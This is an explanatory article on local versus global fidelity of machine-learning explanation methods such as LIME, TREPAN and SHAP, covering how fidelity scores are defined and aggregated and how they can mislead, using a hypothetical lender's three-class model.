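# Global fidelity as a standard for explanation methods

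## What do local and global fidelity mean?

An explanation of a machine-learning model meets the standard of global fidelity if it matches what the model does on every input and for every output the model can give. Local fidelity requires a match only around one input, usually for one output. Both terms come from explainable AI, the branch of machine learning concerned with showing people why a model gives the answers it gives. Many models, especially neural networks, compute their answers from thousands or millions of numerical parameters, and nobody can read a reason off the parameters directly. Researchers have therefore built explanation methods, which take a model (and usually one input) and return something readable, such as a list of reasons or a small set of rules. Fidelity is the degree to which this explanation describes the model correctly. Many papers call it "faithfulness" instead.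 *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) surveys the mathematical definitions and treats the two words as names for one property, while noting that the field has no standard terminology.

A hypothetical lender illustrates the remaining terms. Its model uses three features of each loan application (income, existing debt, and years in the current job) to assign one of three outcomes: approve, decline, or refer to a human loan officer. The model is a classifier, the outcomes are its classes, and each application is an instance. Suppose one applicant earns $30,000 and owes $18,000. The model computes a probability of 0.55 for "decline", 0.30 for "refer", and 0.15 for "approve", so it declines the loan.

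An attribution explains one of those probabilities by giving every feature a score. For "decline", the scores might be +0.30 for debt, +0.10 for income and −0.05 for years in job. The same applicant has different scores for "refer", perhaps with different signs. A surrogate is a simpler model built to imitate the original. A local surrogate imitates it for applications close to this one, while a global surrogate is meant to imitate it for all applications, for instance with the rule "decline if debt exceeds half of income; otherwise approve if income is above $50,000; otherwise refer".

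Checking a surrogate is fairly simple because evaluators can compare its predictions with the model's. An attribution makes no predictions, so, as Subhash and colleagues explain, evaluators often keep only the features it selects, reset the others to baseline values, and run the model on the resulting input.

### Fidelity, accuracy and plausibility

An explanation's fidelity is how closely it matches the model, whether or not the model's predictions are accurate. If the lender's model declines people who would have repaid, a faithful explanation has to give the reasons for those mistaken declines too.

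Researchers who extracted rules from neural networks in the 1990s already distinguished fidelity from accuracy. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that queries a trained network and grows a single decision tree to imitate it. The paper defined fidelity as the percentage of test examples on which the tree and the network choose the same class. Fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9% across four datasets, with trees of at most 15 internal nodes. On the heart-disease data, the network was right 84.5% of the time and the tree 81.8%, and the two agreed on 94.1% of cases. On a set of DNA sequences, the tree was right more often (87.6%) than it agreed with the network (85.7%), so some of its correct answers must have differed from the network's.

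Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, turned that tension into an argument. Write *N*(*x*) for the network's answer, *R*(*x*) for the answer of the extracted rules and *h*(*x*) for the correct answer. Then

fidelity = 1 − Prob[*R*(*x*) ≠ *N*(*x*)]

accuracy = 1 − Prob[*R*(*x*) ≠ *h*(*x*)]

If the network gets a test case wrong, the rules can't match both its answer and the correct one, so they lose either fidelity or accuracy. At 100% fidelity, the rules can only be as accurate as the network. Zhou advised ignoring fidelity when the goal is a good, readable classifier, and ignoring accuracy when the goal is to understand the network, which is the only one of the two goals that matters for explanation.

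Plausibility, meaning how sensible an explanation looks to a person, is separate from both local and global fidelity. A person who sees an odd explanation cannot tell whether the explanation method failed or the model did. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to tell newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, yet the explanation for one of its predictions pointed to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. This implausible explanation was probably faithful, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier could have learned to use the word as a shortcut. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations, lists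 plausibility and fidelity as separate requirements for this reason.

The opposite error is harder to catch. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (Potyka, Yin and Toni, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a credit-scoring model that has learned to give everyone from a certain ethnic group a low score. Most members of the group in the data have low incomes, so a surrogate that uses income and ignores ethnicity can be plausible and match the model's scores on nearly all the available data. It is still wrong about the reasons for those scores, and it makes a biased model look unbiased. Only applicants who break the correlation, such as high earners from the group, would reveal the error. A judgment of global fidelity therefore depends heavily on whether "every instance" means the applications a lender has on file or all the applications the model could receive.

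### LIME and the limits of a local match

Most later discussion of local and global fidelity goes back to the 2016 paper by Ribeiro and colleagues, which introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME explains one instance *x* by choosing, from a family *G* of simple models, the surrogate *g* that solves

ξ(*x*) = argmin over *g* in *G* of [ *L*(*f*, *g*, π*ₓ*) + Ω(*g*) ]

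Here *f* is the model's output for one class, *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f* near *x*, and Ω measures how complicated *g* is. The weight π*ₓ* = exp(−*D*²/σ²) defines "near", where *D* is the distance from *x* and σ is a width the user sets, so distant points have almost no weight.

In practice, LIME makes many altered copies of the instance (for a text, copies with some words missing), runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. The error *L* is the squared difference between the model's output and the weighted sum, multiplied by π*ₓ* and added up over the copies. In the experiments, Ω ruled out any surrogate with more than *K* non-zero weights. If there are several classes, LIME repeats the procedure for each.

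This objective does not reward agreement with the model far from *x*, as Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged. They wrote that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model, so they set local fidelity as the minimum for a meaningful explanation. They warned that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, since a feature can matter a lot around one instance but little across the whole model, or the reverse. Finding explanations that are both globally faithful and interpretable, they wrote, "remains a challenge for complex models".

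An attribution that is right for one applicant can have the wrong sign for another. This can happen with the probability of "refer", the lender's middle class. For an applicant on a low income, earning somewhat more moves the case from "decline" towards "refer", so income should get a positive score. For an applicant on a high income, earning more moves the case from "refer" towards "approve", so the score should be negative.

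### One explanation of the model, or a faithful one for every case

"Global fidelity" has at least two meanings in the literature, and authors seldom say which they intend.

On the whole-model reading, a single explanation describes the model everywhere. TREPAN's tree is an attempt at such an explanation. Rasouli and Yu use this reading in *EXPLAN* when they say that global fidelity concerns the model's overall behaviour "given all inputs", and the LIME paper's remark about globally faithful explanations is most naturally read the same way. This standard is very hard for a short explanation to meet. In *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018) make the general claim that rules for one input or its neighbourhood are more faithful than rules that govern all possible inputs.

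On the case-by-case reading, the standard applies to a method that returns a separate explanation for each pair of instance and class. Each explanation must be faithful for its own pair but need not hold for any other. With 1,000 applications and three classes, the method returns 3,000 attributions. A method could meet this standard and still leave people without an overview, since someone who has read 200 attributions may be unable to predict what the model will do with the next applicant.

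Several measures fit the case-by-case reading but average over instances. "Global consistency" in the *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) measures how often instances that share an explanation also share a prediction, over the distribution of instances that arise in practice. The fidelity score in *ExplainReduce* (2025) is the mean gap, over all instances, between the model's output and the output of the local surrogate assigned to each instance. For classifiers, that gap compares the probabilities of all the classes, whereas TREPAN's percentage considers only the predicted class. Such an average can be excellent even when the explanations for a small group of applicants are worthless, so it matters whether a claim of global fidelity refers to the mean or to the worst case.

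The term also has looser uses. In *A-FMI* (2021), a paper on attributions for image classifiers, global faithfulness means that a method has identified the features that matter overall for a target class. The paper says that this is rarely evaluated and that no framework exists for measuring it.

Many disputes about global fidelity concern only one of its two main readings. The case-by-case reading raises the questions of how to combine scores for single instances into one figure and what one gains by explaining every class of an instance. Three other questions mainly concern the whole-model reading: how short a completely faithful explanation can be, how much of it people can use, and whether anyone can explain the internals of a large neural network. Attempts to combine local explanations into one account start from the case-by-case reading and aim at the whole-model one. Exact explanation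 on every input matters under both readings, and anyone proposing a usable standard would have to specify which reading it uses.

### Every instance and every class

A definition by Potyka and colleagues comes closest to an explicit statement of the full demand. It covers attributions for classifiers with continuous features and concerns only the sign of each score. An attribution method is *locally qualitatively faithful* if, for every input and class label, there is some ε > 0 such that the signs are right for changes smaller than ε. If a feature has a positive score for a class, raising that feature by less than ε must raise the probability of the class, and lowering it by less than ε must reduce the probability. A negative score requires the opposite. The method is *globally* qualitatively faithful if the same holds for changes of any size.

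Both local and global fidelity cover every instance and every class, so both are case-by-case standards in the sense above. "Global" refers to how far one can move from each instance before the sign stops being right.

That extra requirement often cannot be met. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector with one feature, which computes the probability of an anomaly as φ(*x*²), where φ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). The probability is about 0.56 at *x* = −0.5, falls to 0.50 at *x* = 0, and rises to about 0.73 at *x* = 1. Neither a positive nor a negative score at −0.5 is right over the whole range. They conclude that no globally faithful attribution exists for this classifier. Strictly, a score of zero would satisfy the definition, which places no condition on zeros. Their stronger version requires that changing a feature with a zero score leave the probability unchanged, so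 no score at −0.5 can satisfy it over the whole range. The lender's "refer" class has the same problem in reverse, because its probability rises and then falls as income grows.

*CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025), a method that builds global rules from local explanations, also requires a rule set to be "complete", meaning that it can explain every class the model predicts, whether or not the predictions are correct. A run counts as complete if the rules have better than chance precision and there is at least one rule for each of these classes. This requirement guards against leaving out a class, which an overall agreement score can hide. If the lender's model refers only 3% of applicants, a surrogate that never predicts "refer" can still agree with it 97% of the time. But a rule set could meet this requirement and still misdescribe most of the referred applicants.

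The full criterion, fidelity for every instance and every class, cannot be credited to any one author. Ribeiro and colleagues used the phrase "global fidelity" in 2016 without defining it formally, and Rasouli and Yu specified the inputs but did not mention classes. Researchers have also paid little attention to measuring whether explanations cover every case. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics in their review into 41 groups, of which 18 directly address fidelity and two address coverage. The review cites eight papers that proposed metrics for input coverage and one that did so for output coverage. These counts do not show how often anyone uses the metrics.

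Current work on evaluation still tends to fix one instance and one class. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, study measures that score an explanation of the class the model predicted for a given input. Even there they find no agreed definition. They compare three measures:

- *Infidelity* is the error made when one uses the attribution to predict how the model's score changes as the input changes.
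- *Sufficiency* is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the model sees only the features the explanation selects. A small drop is good.
- *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those features are taken away, and a large drop is good.

Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these measures can rank the same explanations in opposite order. A claim that a method is faithful on every instance and every class is therefore incomplete without a specified measure.

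Shanklin and colleagues' case study resembles the invented lender. In the United States, a creditor that turns down an application must send the applicant a notice with the principal reasons, and they read the rules as requiring that those reasons reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. This duty concerns one applicant and the outcome that applicant received. A lender could meet it for everyone it declines without explaining any "refer" outcome, but an auditor who wanted to know how the model treats applicants in general would need much more.

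## How are scores for single instances combined into one global score?

Suppose the lender runs its model on 1,000 applications and a method explains the predicted class of each (explanations of the other two classes raise separate questions). An auditor picks a measure of fidelity and a pass mark, and gets these results:

| Predicted class | Applications | Faithful explanations | Share faithful |
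|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 900 | 890 | 98.9% |
| Decline | 90 | 63 | 70% |
| Refer | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The auditor can turn this table into several global scores. If every application counts equally, the score is 953 out of 1,000, or 95.3%. If every class counts equally, it is the mean of the three shares, about 56%. The minimum is 0 over both classes and single applications. A quantile score depends on which percentile the auditor chooses. Since 4.7% of the explanations fail, the 4th percentile is a fail and the 5th is a pass.

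All of these figures are correct, but they suit different purposes. The instance mean is the chance that the explanation of a randomly chosen application is faithful, so a lender could use it to estimate how many misleading letters it will send. The class mean suits someone who wants to know whether each outcome has good explanations, including the rare ones. The minimum is the right figure for promising every applicant a faithful explanation, but testing a sample cannot prove that the promise holds. Even after 1,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. One botched measurement can also set the minimum to zero.

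According to a catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, a German research centre for artificial intelligence, Moradi and Samwald (2021) calculate a surrogate's fidelity separately for each class when the data are imbalanced. They group the cases either by true label or by the model's prediction. Grouping by prediction fits the purpose better here, because the true label of a loan application describes the borrower rather than the model.

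### How a score for one instance is built

The auditor's passes and fails already depend on earlier choices. Shanklin and colleagues break a fidelity score for one instance into three parts: the altered inputs that the evaluator compares with the original, the rule for assessing the model's response to each, and the rule for combining those assessments. In symbols,

Faith(*e*; *x*, *s*) = 𝒜 over ω ~ ν of ℓ(ω; *s*)

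Here *e* is the explanation of instance *x*, and *s* is the model's score for the class it predicted. The evaluator draws comparisons ω from a distribution ν, assesses each with ℓ, and combines the results with 𝒜. For infidelity, each ω is a random change to the input, ℓ is the negative squared error of the attribution's prediction (so higher is better), and 𝒜 is the mean.

Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this form, and seven of them take a mean. The eighth, faithfulness correlation, replaces random groups of features with baseline values and correlates the drop in the model's score with the sum of each group's attributions. Doubling every attribution leaves this correlation unchanged but alters infidelity, so the combining rule partly determines whether the size of the attributions matters or only their proportions. None of the eight takes a minimum or a quantile,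 although both would be allowed, since the main condition on 𝒜 for single-number assessments is that raising one assessment must never lower the global score.

The functional covers one instance. A global score needs a second layer of the same kind:

Global = ℬ over *x* ~ μ of Faith(*eₓ*; *x*, *s*)

where μ is the distribution of instances and ℬ is another combining rule. Both layers can be means. One well-known measure for image heatmaps, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the drop in the model's score over successive steps of altering the image, and then averages the results over images. A failure can disappear at either layer.

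The second layer cannot settle a disagreement in the first. To prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank explanations in opposite orders, Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four on-or-off features and an instance with all four switched on. The model's score there is 20, and it falls by 12, 3, 2 and 1 when one switches off each feature alone. They compare three attributions, and use the two highest-scoring features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

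| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each of the three measures ranks a different attribution highest. The first attribution exactly predicts the drop in score from removing any single feature, but its top two features alone preserve almost none of the score. If every instance in a dataset were like this one, the mean, the minimum and every quantile would be equal for each measure, and the three measures would still rank different attributions highest. A global score therefore cannot be more neutral than the local measure it is computed from.

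### Consistency and sufficiency

*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* takes a different route. Its two measures compare an instance with other instances that actually occur, so the distribution μ enters the local score as well as the global one. Its authors, Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, write *f*(*x*) for the model's predicted class and *e*(*x*) for the explanation. Local consistency is the chance that another instance with the same explanation also has the same prediction, and global consistency is its average:

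*mᶜ*(*x*) = Pr[ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*′) = *e*(*x*) ]

*mᶜ* = E[ *mᶜ*(*x*) ]

Suppose 100 applicants receive the explanation "debt exceeds half of income", and the model declines 90 of them and refers 10. Local consistency is 0.9 for each declined applicant and 0.1 for each referred one. The group average is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which is fairly high even though ten applicants received an explanation that usually goes with a different outcome.

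Sufficiency asks for more. It counts every instance to which the explanation applies, including those that received another explanation:

*mˢ*(*x*) = Pr[ *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) | *e*(*x*) applies to *x*′ ]

*mˢ* = E[ *mˢ*(*x*) ]

This sufficiency is unrelated to the one that Shanklin and colleagues compare, which is a drop in probability. Suppose another 50 applicants also have debts above half of their income, but the model approves them and the method gives a different reason. For a declined applicant in the first group, consistency is still 0.9, but sufficiency falls to 90/150, or 0.6, because the stated reason also applies to the 50 approved applicants.

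Global consistency can also be understood as the accuracy of someone who sees only the explanation and has to guess the model's class. For the debt explanation, this person guesses at random, saying "decline" 90% of the time and "refer" 10% of the time. The guess is right 82% of the time, which is exactly the consistency of the group. Dasgupta and colleagues call this guesser a Gibbs decoder. A decoder that always names the most common class, here "decline", would be right 90% of the time. They show that the Gibbs decoder's error is at least as large as this decoder's and at most twice as large (here 18% against 10%).

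In the guessing game, an "explanation" that merely named the predicted class would have perfect consistency but give no reasons for the prediction. Sufficiency rules this out by requiring that one can tell whether an explanation applies from the instance alone, without its prediction. But an explanation that repeated the entire input would still score perfectly on both measures.

For a decision tree fitted to the model's predictions, the explanation of an instance is the list of conditions on its path to a leaf. Those conditions apply to an instance exactly when it lands in that leaf, so the two measures coincide:

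*mᶜ* = *mˢ* = 1 − Σ over leaves of μ(leaf) × Gini(leaf)

The Gini index of a leaf is one minus the sum of the squared shares of each predicted class, so it is zero when the model predicts the same class for every case in the leaf. The older measure, percentage of agreement, gives a lower bound on consistency. Craven and Shavlik's heart-disease tree has 94.1% agreement, so a smart decoder would err on at most 5.9% of cases and the random decoder on at most twice that, 11.8%. The tree's consistency on those cases is therefore at least 88.2%.

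### Why explanations have to recur

To estimate consistency, an evaluator takes a sample of *n* instances and checks, for each, what share of the others with the same explanation also have the same prediction:

estimate = (1/*n*) Σᵢ (*N*[*e*(*xᵢ*), *f*(*xᵢ*)] − 1) / (*N*[*e*(*xᵢ*)] − 1)

*N*[*e*] is the number of sampled instances with that explanation, and *N*[*e*, *f*] is the number of those that also share the prediction. If an explanation appears only once, there is nothing to compare it with, so its term counts as zero. The estimate is therefore too low when many explanations are unique. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that the mean squared error is at most ε once the sample size *n* reaches *r* × (12/ε) × log(3/ε), where *r* is the number of distinct explanations.

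One test of the effect used decision trees that served as their own explanations, so the true score was always 1. For a tree with 64 leaves, a very small sample gave an accurate estimate. For one with 2,048 leaves, the estimate reached only 0.9 after 4,300 records. Another test, on movie reviews, used a method that highlighted every word of a review. Its true score was 1, but its estimated score was 0 because no two reviews were identical.

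This is a serious problem for attributions, which are usually lists of decimal numbers that hardly ever repeat. SHAP, an attribution method based on a rule from game theory for dividing up a total, has perfect consistency because its scores add up to the model's output minus a constant, so two instances with identical scores must have the same output. Yet on six datasets the estimated consistency of the raw SHAP scores ranged from 0 to 0.03. Coarse rounding raised it to 0.95 on census records and left it at 0 on chess positions, where keeping only the signs of the scores gave 0.33. The estimate for SHAP therefore depends mostly on how one rounds the scores. Dasgupta and colleagues also prove that no test can settle some cases. They construct two explanation methods that give the same explanations on every finite sample, with probability 1, although consistency and sufficiency are both 1 for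 one method and both 0.5 for the other.

Greater precision can make the problem worse. The Anchors method returns a rule meant to give the same prediction for nearly every instance that satisfies it. For one person in the census data, raising the required precision from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the estimated sufficiency from 0.95 to 0.98. But only 53 people in the test set received the stricter rule, compared with 2,364 who received the looser one.

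Because both measures use μ, they also change when the population does. Dasgupta and colleagues randomly split the census test set into two populations, with about three-quarters of the lower earners in the first and about three-quarters of the higher earners in the second. With the same model, Anchors had the highest consistency of four methods in the first population (0.934), and SHAP had the highest in the second (0.885). They advise against deploying an explanation method before checking it on the population it will be used on.

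A plain average of passes and fails also changes with the mix of cases. Suppose the lender's next 1,000 applications include 810 approvals, 90 declines and 100 referrals, and the share of faithful explanations in each class stays the same. The instance mean falls from 95.3% to 86.4%, while the class mean remains at 56%. A lender that reports an instance mean should also report the mix of cases used to calculate it.

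### Does global fidelity imply local fidelity?

Ribeiro and colleagues warned in the LIME paper that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, but they held that global fidelity does imply local fidelity. Whether the second claim is true depends on how one combines the scores for single instances.

Worst-case fidelity across all inputs guarantees at least the same fidelity near any single input. For example, if a surrogate's output is within 0.01 of the model's on every possible input, it is within 0.01 on every input near a given applicant.

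For average fidelity, it can fail. Let *e* be the surrogate's average error over all instances, and take a neighbourhood that contains a share *m* of them. The overall average is a weighted sum of the error inside and outside the neighbourhood:

*e* = *m* × (error inside) + (1 − *m*) × (error outside)

The second term cannot be negative, so the average error inside the neighbourhood is at most *e*/*m*. With *e* = 0.01 and a neighbourhood that holds 10% of instances (*m* = 0.1), the bound is 0.1, which is still informative. With *m* = 0.005, the bound is 2, which is uninformative if errors cannot exceed 1, and the surrogate could be wrong about every applicant in the neighbourhood. The same bound applies to classes. In the auditor's table, the overall failure rate is 4.7% and referred applicants are 1% of the total, so the bound on their failure rate is 470%, while the actual rate was 100%.

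The implication is weak for LIME's own neighbourhoods, because many of the altered copies in them would never arise in practice. These neighbourhoods' share *m* of the real distribution is close to zero, so a surrogate's average error on real data puts almost no limit on its error within them.

Even a worst-case score covers only the model's outputs. Suppose the surrogate gives two similar applicants probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51, and the model gives them 0.51 and 0.50. The surrogate is never off by more than 0.01, but it ranks the two applicants in the wrong order. To show applicants which small changes would help them, the surrogate must also match the model's slopes, and a small gap in outputs does not guarantee that.

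The bound does become useful when an explanation relies on few features, because many instances then match it. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) work this out for explanations that are short weighted sums of yes-or-no features. They draw neighbours of an instance by flipping each feature independently with a probability that falls as a locality setting σ rises. They then define two errors:

- *Fidelity error* is the average squared gap, over all the neighbours, between the weighted sum and the model's output.
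- *Relevance error* is the average squared gap between the model's output for the instance and its output for those neighbours that get the same weighted sum as the instance. These are the cases the explanation treats as equivalent to it.

They divide both by four, so that for a two-class model the relevance error is simply the chance that an equivalent neighbour gets a different prediction. If the explanation uses at most *k* features, a random neighbour matches the instance on all of them with probability at least (1 + *e*^(−σ))^(−*k*), where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms. This probability plays the part of *m*, and it follows that

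relevance error ≤ (1 + *e*^(−σ))^*k* × fidelity error

With five features, the factor is about 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.3 at σ = 3. The proof also requires the weighted sum to equal the model's output at the instance itself, a condition that Koriche and colleagues call anchoring and that LIME does not enforce.

Researchers compared LIME with their own anchored method on neural networks for 16 datasets, using ten instances from each, five features and σ = 1. LIME did not reproduce the model's output at the explained instance in any of the 160 cases. Its fidelity error was lower than the anchored method's on 14 of the 16 datasets, but its relevance error was higher on 15 and tied on the last. On the Nomao dataset, LIME's fidelity error was 0.190 against 0.227 for the anchored method. Its relevance error was 0.405 against 0.225, meaning that about 40% of the neighbours that LIME's explanations treated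 as equivalent to the instance got the other prediction.

Koriche and colleagues set out to improve relevance, and their results varied a lot between instances, so the size of LIME's deficit on any one dataset is uncertain. The reversal across nearly all the datasets is harder to dismiss. It occurs within the neighbourhood of a single instance, before any averaging over a dataset. LIME would rank above the anchored method on most of these datasets by global mean fidelity error, even though its explanations were less reliable for the cases a reader would apply them to.

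### Averages of unreliable measurements

Averaging over many instances reduces random noise, but it does not correct a measure that errs in the same direction every time or one that is affected by something other than the explanation.

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) studied heatmaps for a model that sorts breast MRI scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. They removed patches from each of 116 test scans, starting with the patch that the heatmap ranked highest, and plotted the model's confidence as it fell. Each scan's score is the area under this curve, so lower is better. They averaged the scores within each class and then across the three classes, so that rare classes count as much as common ones.

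The result depended on what "removing" a patch meant. When they painted patches black, with a value far outside the range of real scans, a random ordering of patches scored 0.355 and every heatmap method came within 0.01 of it. When they instead blocked the patches inside the model's computation, the random ordering scored 0.512, while the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. Black patches probably hid this difference because they are so unlike anything in the training data that they disrupt the model wherever they fall. An evaluator who used only black patches could have concluded that the heatmaps were worthless. The ranking also changed with the protocol. Gradient Attention Rollout was marginally ahead under black patches, and Grad-CAM was ahead under white ones. Those differences are small and the confidence intervals overlap, so the loss of contrast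 with random ordering is the stronger finding.

A more direct check is to give the measures explanations that are already known to be right. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, trained decision trees on synthetic images of circles, squares and crosses. A tree's path for an image shows exactly which pixels it consulted. They took those pixels as the explanation, weighted them by a standard measure of how well each split separates the data, and ran four fidelity measures on 2,000 images. They repeated the test with textured backgrounds, on which blacked-out pixels look more out of place:

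| Measure | Perfect value | Plain background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness correlation | 1 | 0.787 | 0.298 |
| Faithfulness estimate | 1 | 0.775 | 0.487 |
| Region perturbation | 1 | 0.219 | 0.233 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 5.99 | about 86 million |

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that none of the four is reliable enough for real use. That is probably too strong, because their reference explanation is partly their own construction. The path establishes which pixels mattered, but they chose the weights, which need not be proportional to the changes in output that faithfulness correlation compares them with. Region perturbation is an average drop in the model's output, so even an ideal explanation need not score 1. The change between the two backgrounds is better evidence, because faithfulness correlation fell by more than half even though the method of explanation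 was the same in both tests.

Their figures also show that a single extreme score can strongly affect the mean of an unbounded measure. On plain backgrounds, infidelity ranged from 0 to 481, with a mean of about 6. On textured backgrounds, the worst of the 2,000 images scored about 48 billion, which accounts for more than a quarter of the mean. A median would have been far less sensitive to that image, but it also ignores how bad the worst half of the explanations are. Anyone who averages such a measure should at least publish the spread.

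### Gaps between groups of people

An average score can hide explanation errors that fall mostly on one group. Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, give the example of an imaginary hospital whose diagnostic model relies on irrelevant features such as zip code. The explanations for male patients reveal this, so doctors learn to overrule the model. The explanations for female patients wrongly point to fever and heart rate, so doctors trust it. The women get worse diagnoses, although the model is equally flawed for both groups.

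To see whether such gaps occur, they tested six explanation methods on German credit records, student grades, and records from COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. They used a simple linear model and a neural network on each dataset. For every instance, they added a little noise to all the features outside the explanation's top five and measured how much the predicted probability changed. A large change means that the explanation left out something important. They then compared the mean change between groups, by sex in the first two datasets and by race in the third, over five random splits of the data.

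The groups differed significantly in 11 of the 36 combinations, and seven of those 11 involved the neural network. Chance alone would produce about two significant differences, so the results support the claim that gaps between groups are common. They are weak evidence about any particular method or dataset, because with five splits the smallest possible *p*-value is about 0.008, which would not be significant after a strict correction for 36 comparisons.

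*The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias* (2022) turns this concern into two numbers, which an audit would report next to the mean. The first is the difference between average fidelity and the fidelity of the worst-off group, and the second is the mean difference in fidelity between groups. If the lender's three classes are treated as groups, the first number is 95.3 percentage points and the second, averaged over the three pairs of classes, is about 66. With either number, a reader who had seen only the headline figure of 95.3% would have noticed the problem.

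Both numbers depend on which groups the auditor thinks to compare. The 27 unfaithful explanations among the lender's declined applicants might be scattered at random, or they might all belong to applicants under 25. The share of faithful explanations for declined applicants is 70% either way, and only an auditor who had recorded age could distinguish the two cases.

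## What does faithfulness across all classes add?

A classifier scores every class for each instance, but most evaluations of fidelity test only the explanation of the predicted class.

Explaining a class the model did not choose is useful because it describes what the model might answer if the input changed. Sokol and Flach (2025), in *LIMETREE*, give the example of a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. The classifier gives "tennis ball" a probability of 99.28%, "golden retriever" 0.67% and "Labrador retriever" 0.04%. When they cover the ball, "golden retriever" rises to 97%. Someone who had seen only a faithful explanation of "tennis ball" would know that the ball mattered, but not what the classifier would answer without it.

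Explaining every class takes a lot of computation. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images, so a separate explanation for each class in each image would mean 50 million explanations. At the speeds *A-FMI* reports for one graphics card, the heatmap method Grad-CAM would need about 17 days, at 0.029 seconds per explanation. XRAI, which scores whole regions of an image, takes 14.6 seconds per explanation and would need about 23 years. LIME and similar methods scale better because each query to the model returns the probabilities of all the classes, so only the fitting has to be repeated for each class.

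Most of those 50 million explanations concern classes with almost no probability, and how hard they are to get right depends on the measure. If a class has a probability of 0.0001, an explanation that gives no feature any weight will predict that probability almost perfectly, in absolute terms, for small changes to the image. These easy successes would inflate an average over all classes. On a logarithmic scale, the same explanation scores badly, because a fall from 0.0001 to 0.00001 counts as much as a fall from 0.5 to 0.05. A reasonable compromise is to test every class that gets a noticeable probability on either the input or some altered copy of it. That would include the golden retriever and leave out most other classes.

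### Why classes cannot be explained one at a time

Most neural classifiers first compute an unbounded score, or logit, for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If *zₖ* is the score of class *k*, its probability is

*pₖ* = *e*^(*zₖ*) / Σⱼ *e*^(*zⱼ*)

Adding the same function *g*(*x*) to every score multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by *e*^(*g*(*x*)), so the probabilities stay the same for every input. But the attribution of each score now includes the attribution of *g*. Two models with identical probabilities can therefore have quite different explanations of the same class score.

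Explaining the logarithm of the probability avoids this. Taking logs of the formula gives

log *pₖ* = *zₖ* − log Σⱼ *e*^(*zⱼ*)

The gradient of the last term is Σⱼ *e*^(*zⱼ*)∇*zⱼ* divided by Σⱼ *e*^(*zⱼ*), which is the mean of all the score gradients, weighted by probability. So

∇log *pₖ* = ∇*zₖ* − Σⱼ *pⱼ*∇*zⱼ*

If every score contains *g*, then ∇*g* appears once in the first term and once in the mean, and cancels.

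Suppose another lender's model gives an applicant probabilities of 0.55 for "decline", 0.30 for "refer" and 0.15 for "approve". The table shows how fast each score changes with an extra $10,000 of debt, an extra $10,000 of income or an extra year in the job, and what is left after subtracting the weighted mean:

| Feature | Score slopes (decline, refer, approve) | Weighted mean | Log-probability slopes (decline, refer, approve) |
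|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | +0.5, +0.4, +0.1 | +0.41 | +0.09, −0.01, −0.31 |
| Income | −0.2, +0.1, +0.4 | −0.02 | −0.18, +0.12, +0.42 |
| Years in job | +0.2, +0.2, +0.2 | +0.20 | 0, 0, 0 |

More debt raises the score for "refer" but makes that outcome slightly less likely, because the score for "decline" rises faster. Years in the job has the same positive slope in all three scores, so it has no effect on any probability. If the lender subtracted 0.45 from all three scores for each $10,000 of debt, the debt slope for "refer" would change from +0.4 to −0.05, but no applicant's probabilities would change.

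An attribution of the score is still faithful to the score, which is a real quantity inside the network, but an applicant wants to know about the outcome, which depends only on differences between scores. For a choice between two classes *a* and *b*, log(*pₐ*/*p_b*) = *zₐ* − *z_b*, and the common function cancels here too. For "decline" against "refer", the slopes of this difference are +0.1 for debt, −0.3 for income and 0 for years in the job. Income therefore matters most to that choice, although debt has the largest slope in the score for "decline".

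Explanations of different classes also constrain each other. Probabilities add up to 1, so if a feature raises one of them, it must lower at least one other, and its slopes across all the classes must add up to zero. With two classes, the second explanation is the first with its signs reversed. With three or more, each explanation adds information except the last, which follows from the others. Checking that the slopes add up to zero does not require running the model. LIME can fail this check when a limit on the number of features leads it to pick different features for different classes.

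### Do explanation methods distinguish between classes?

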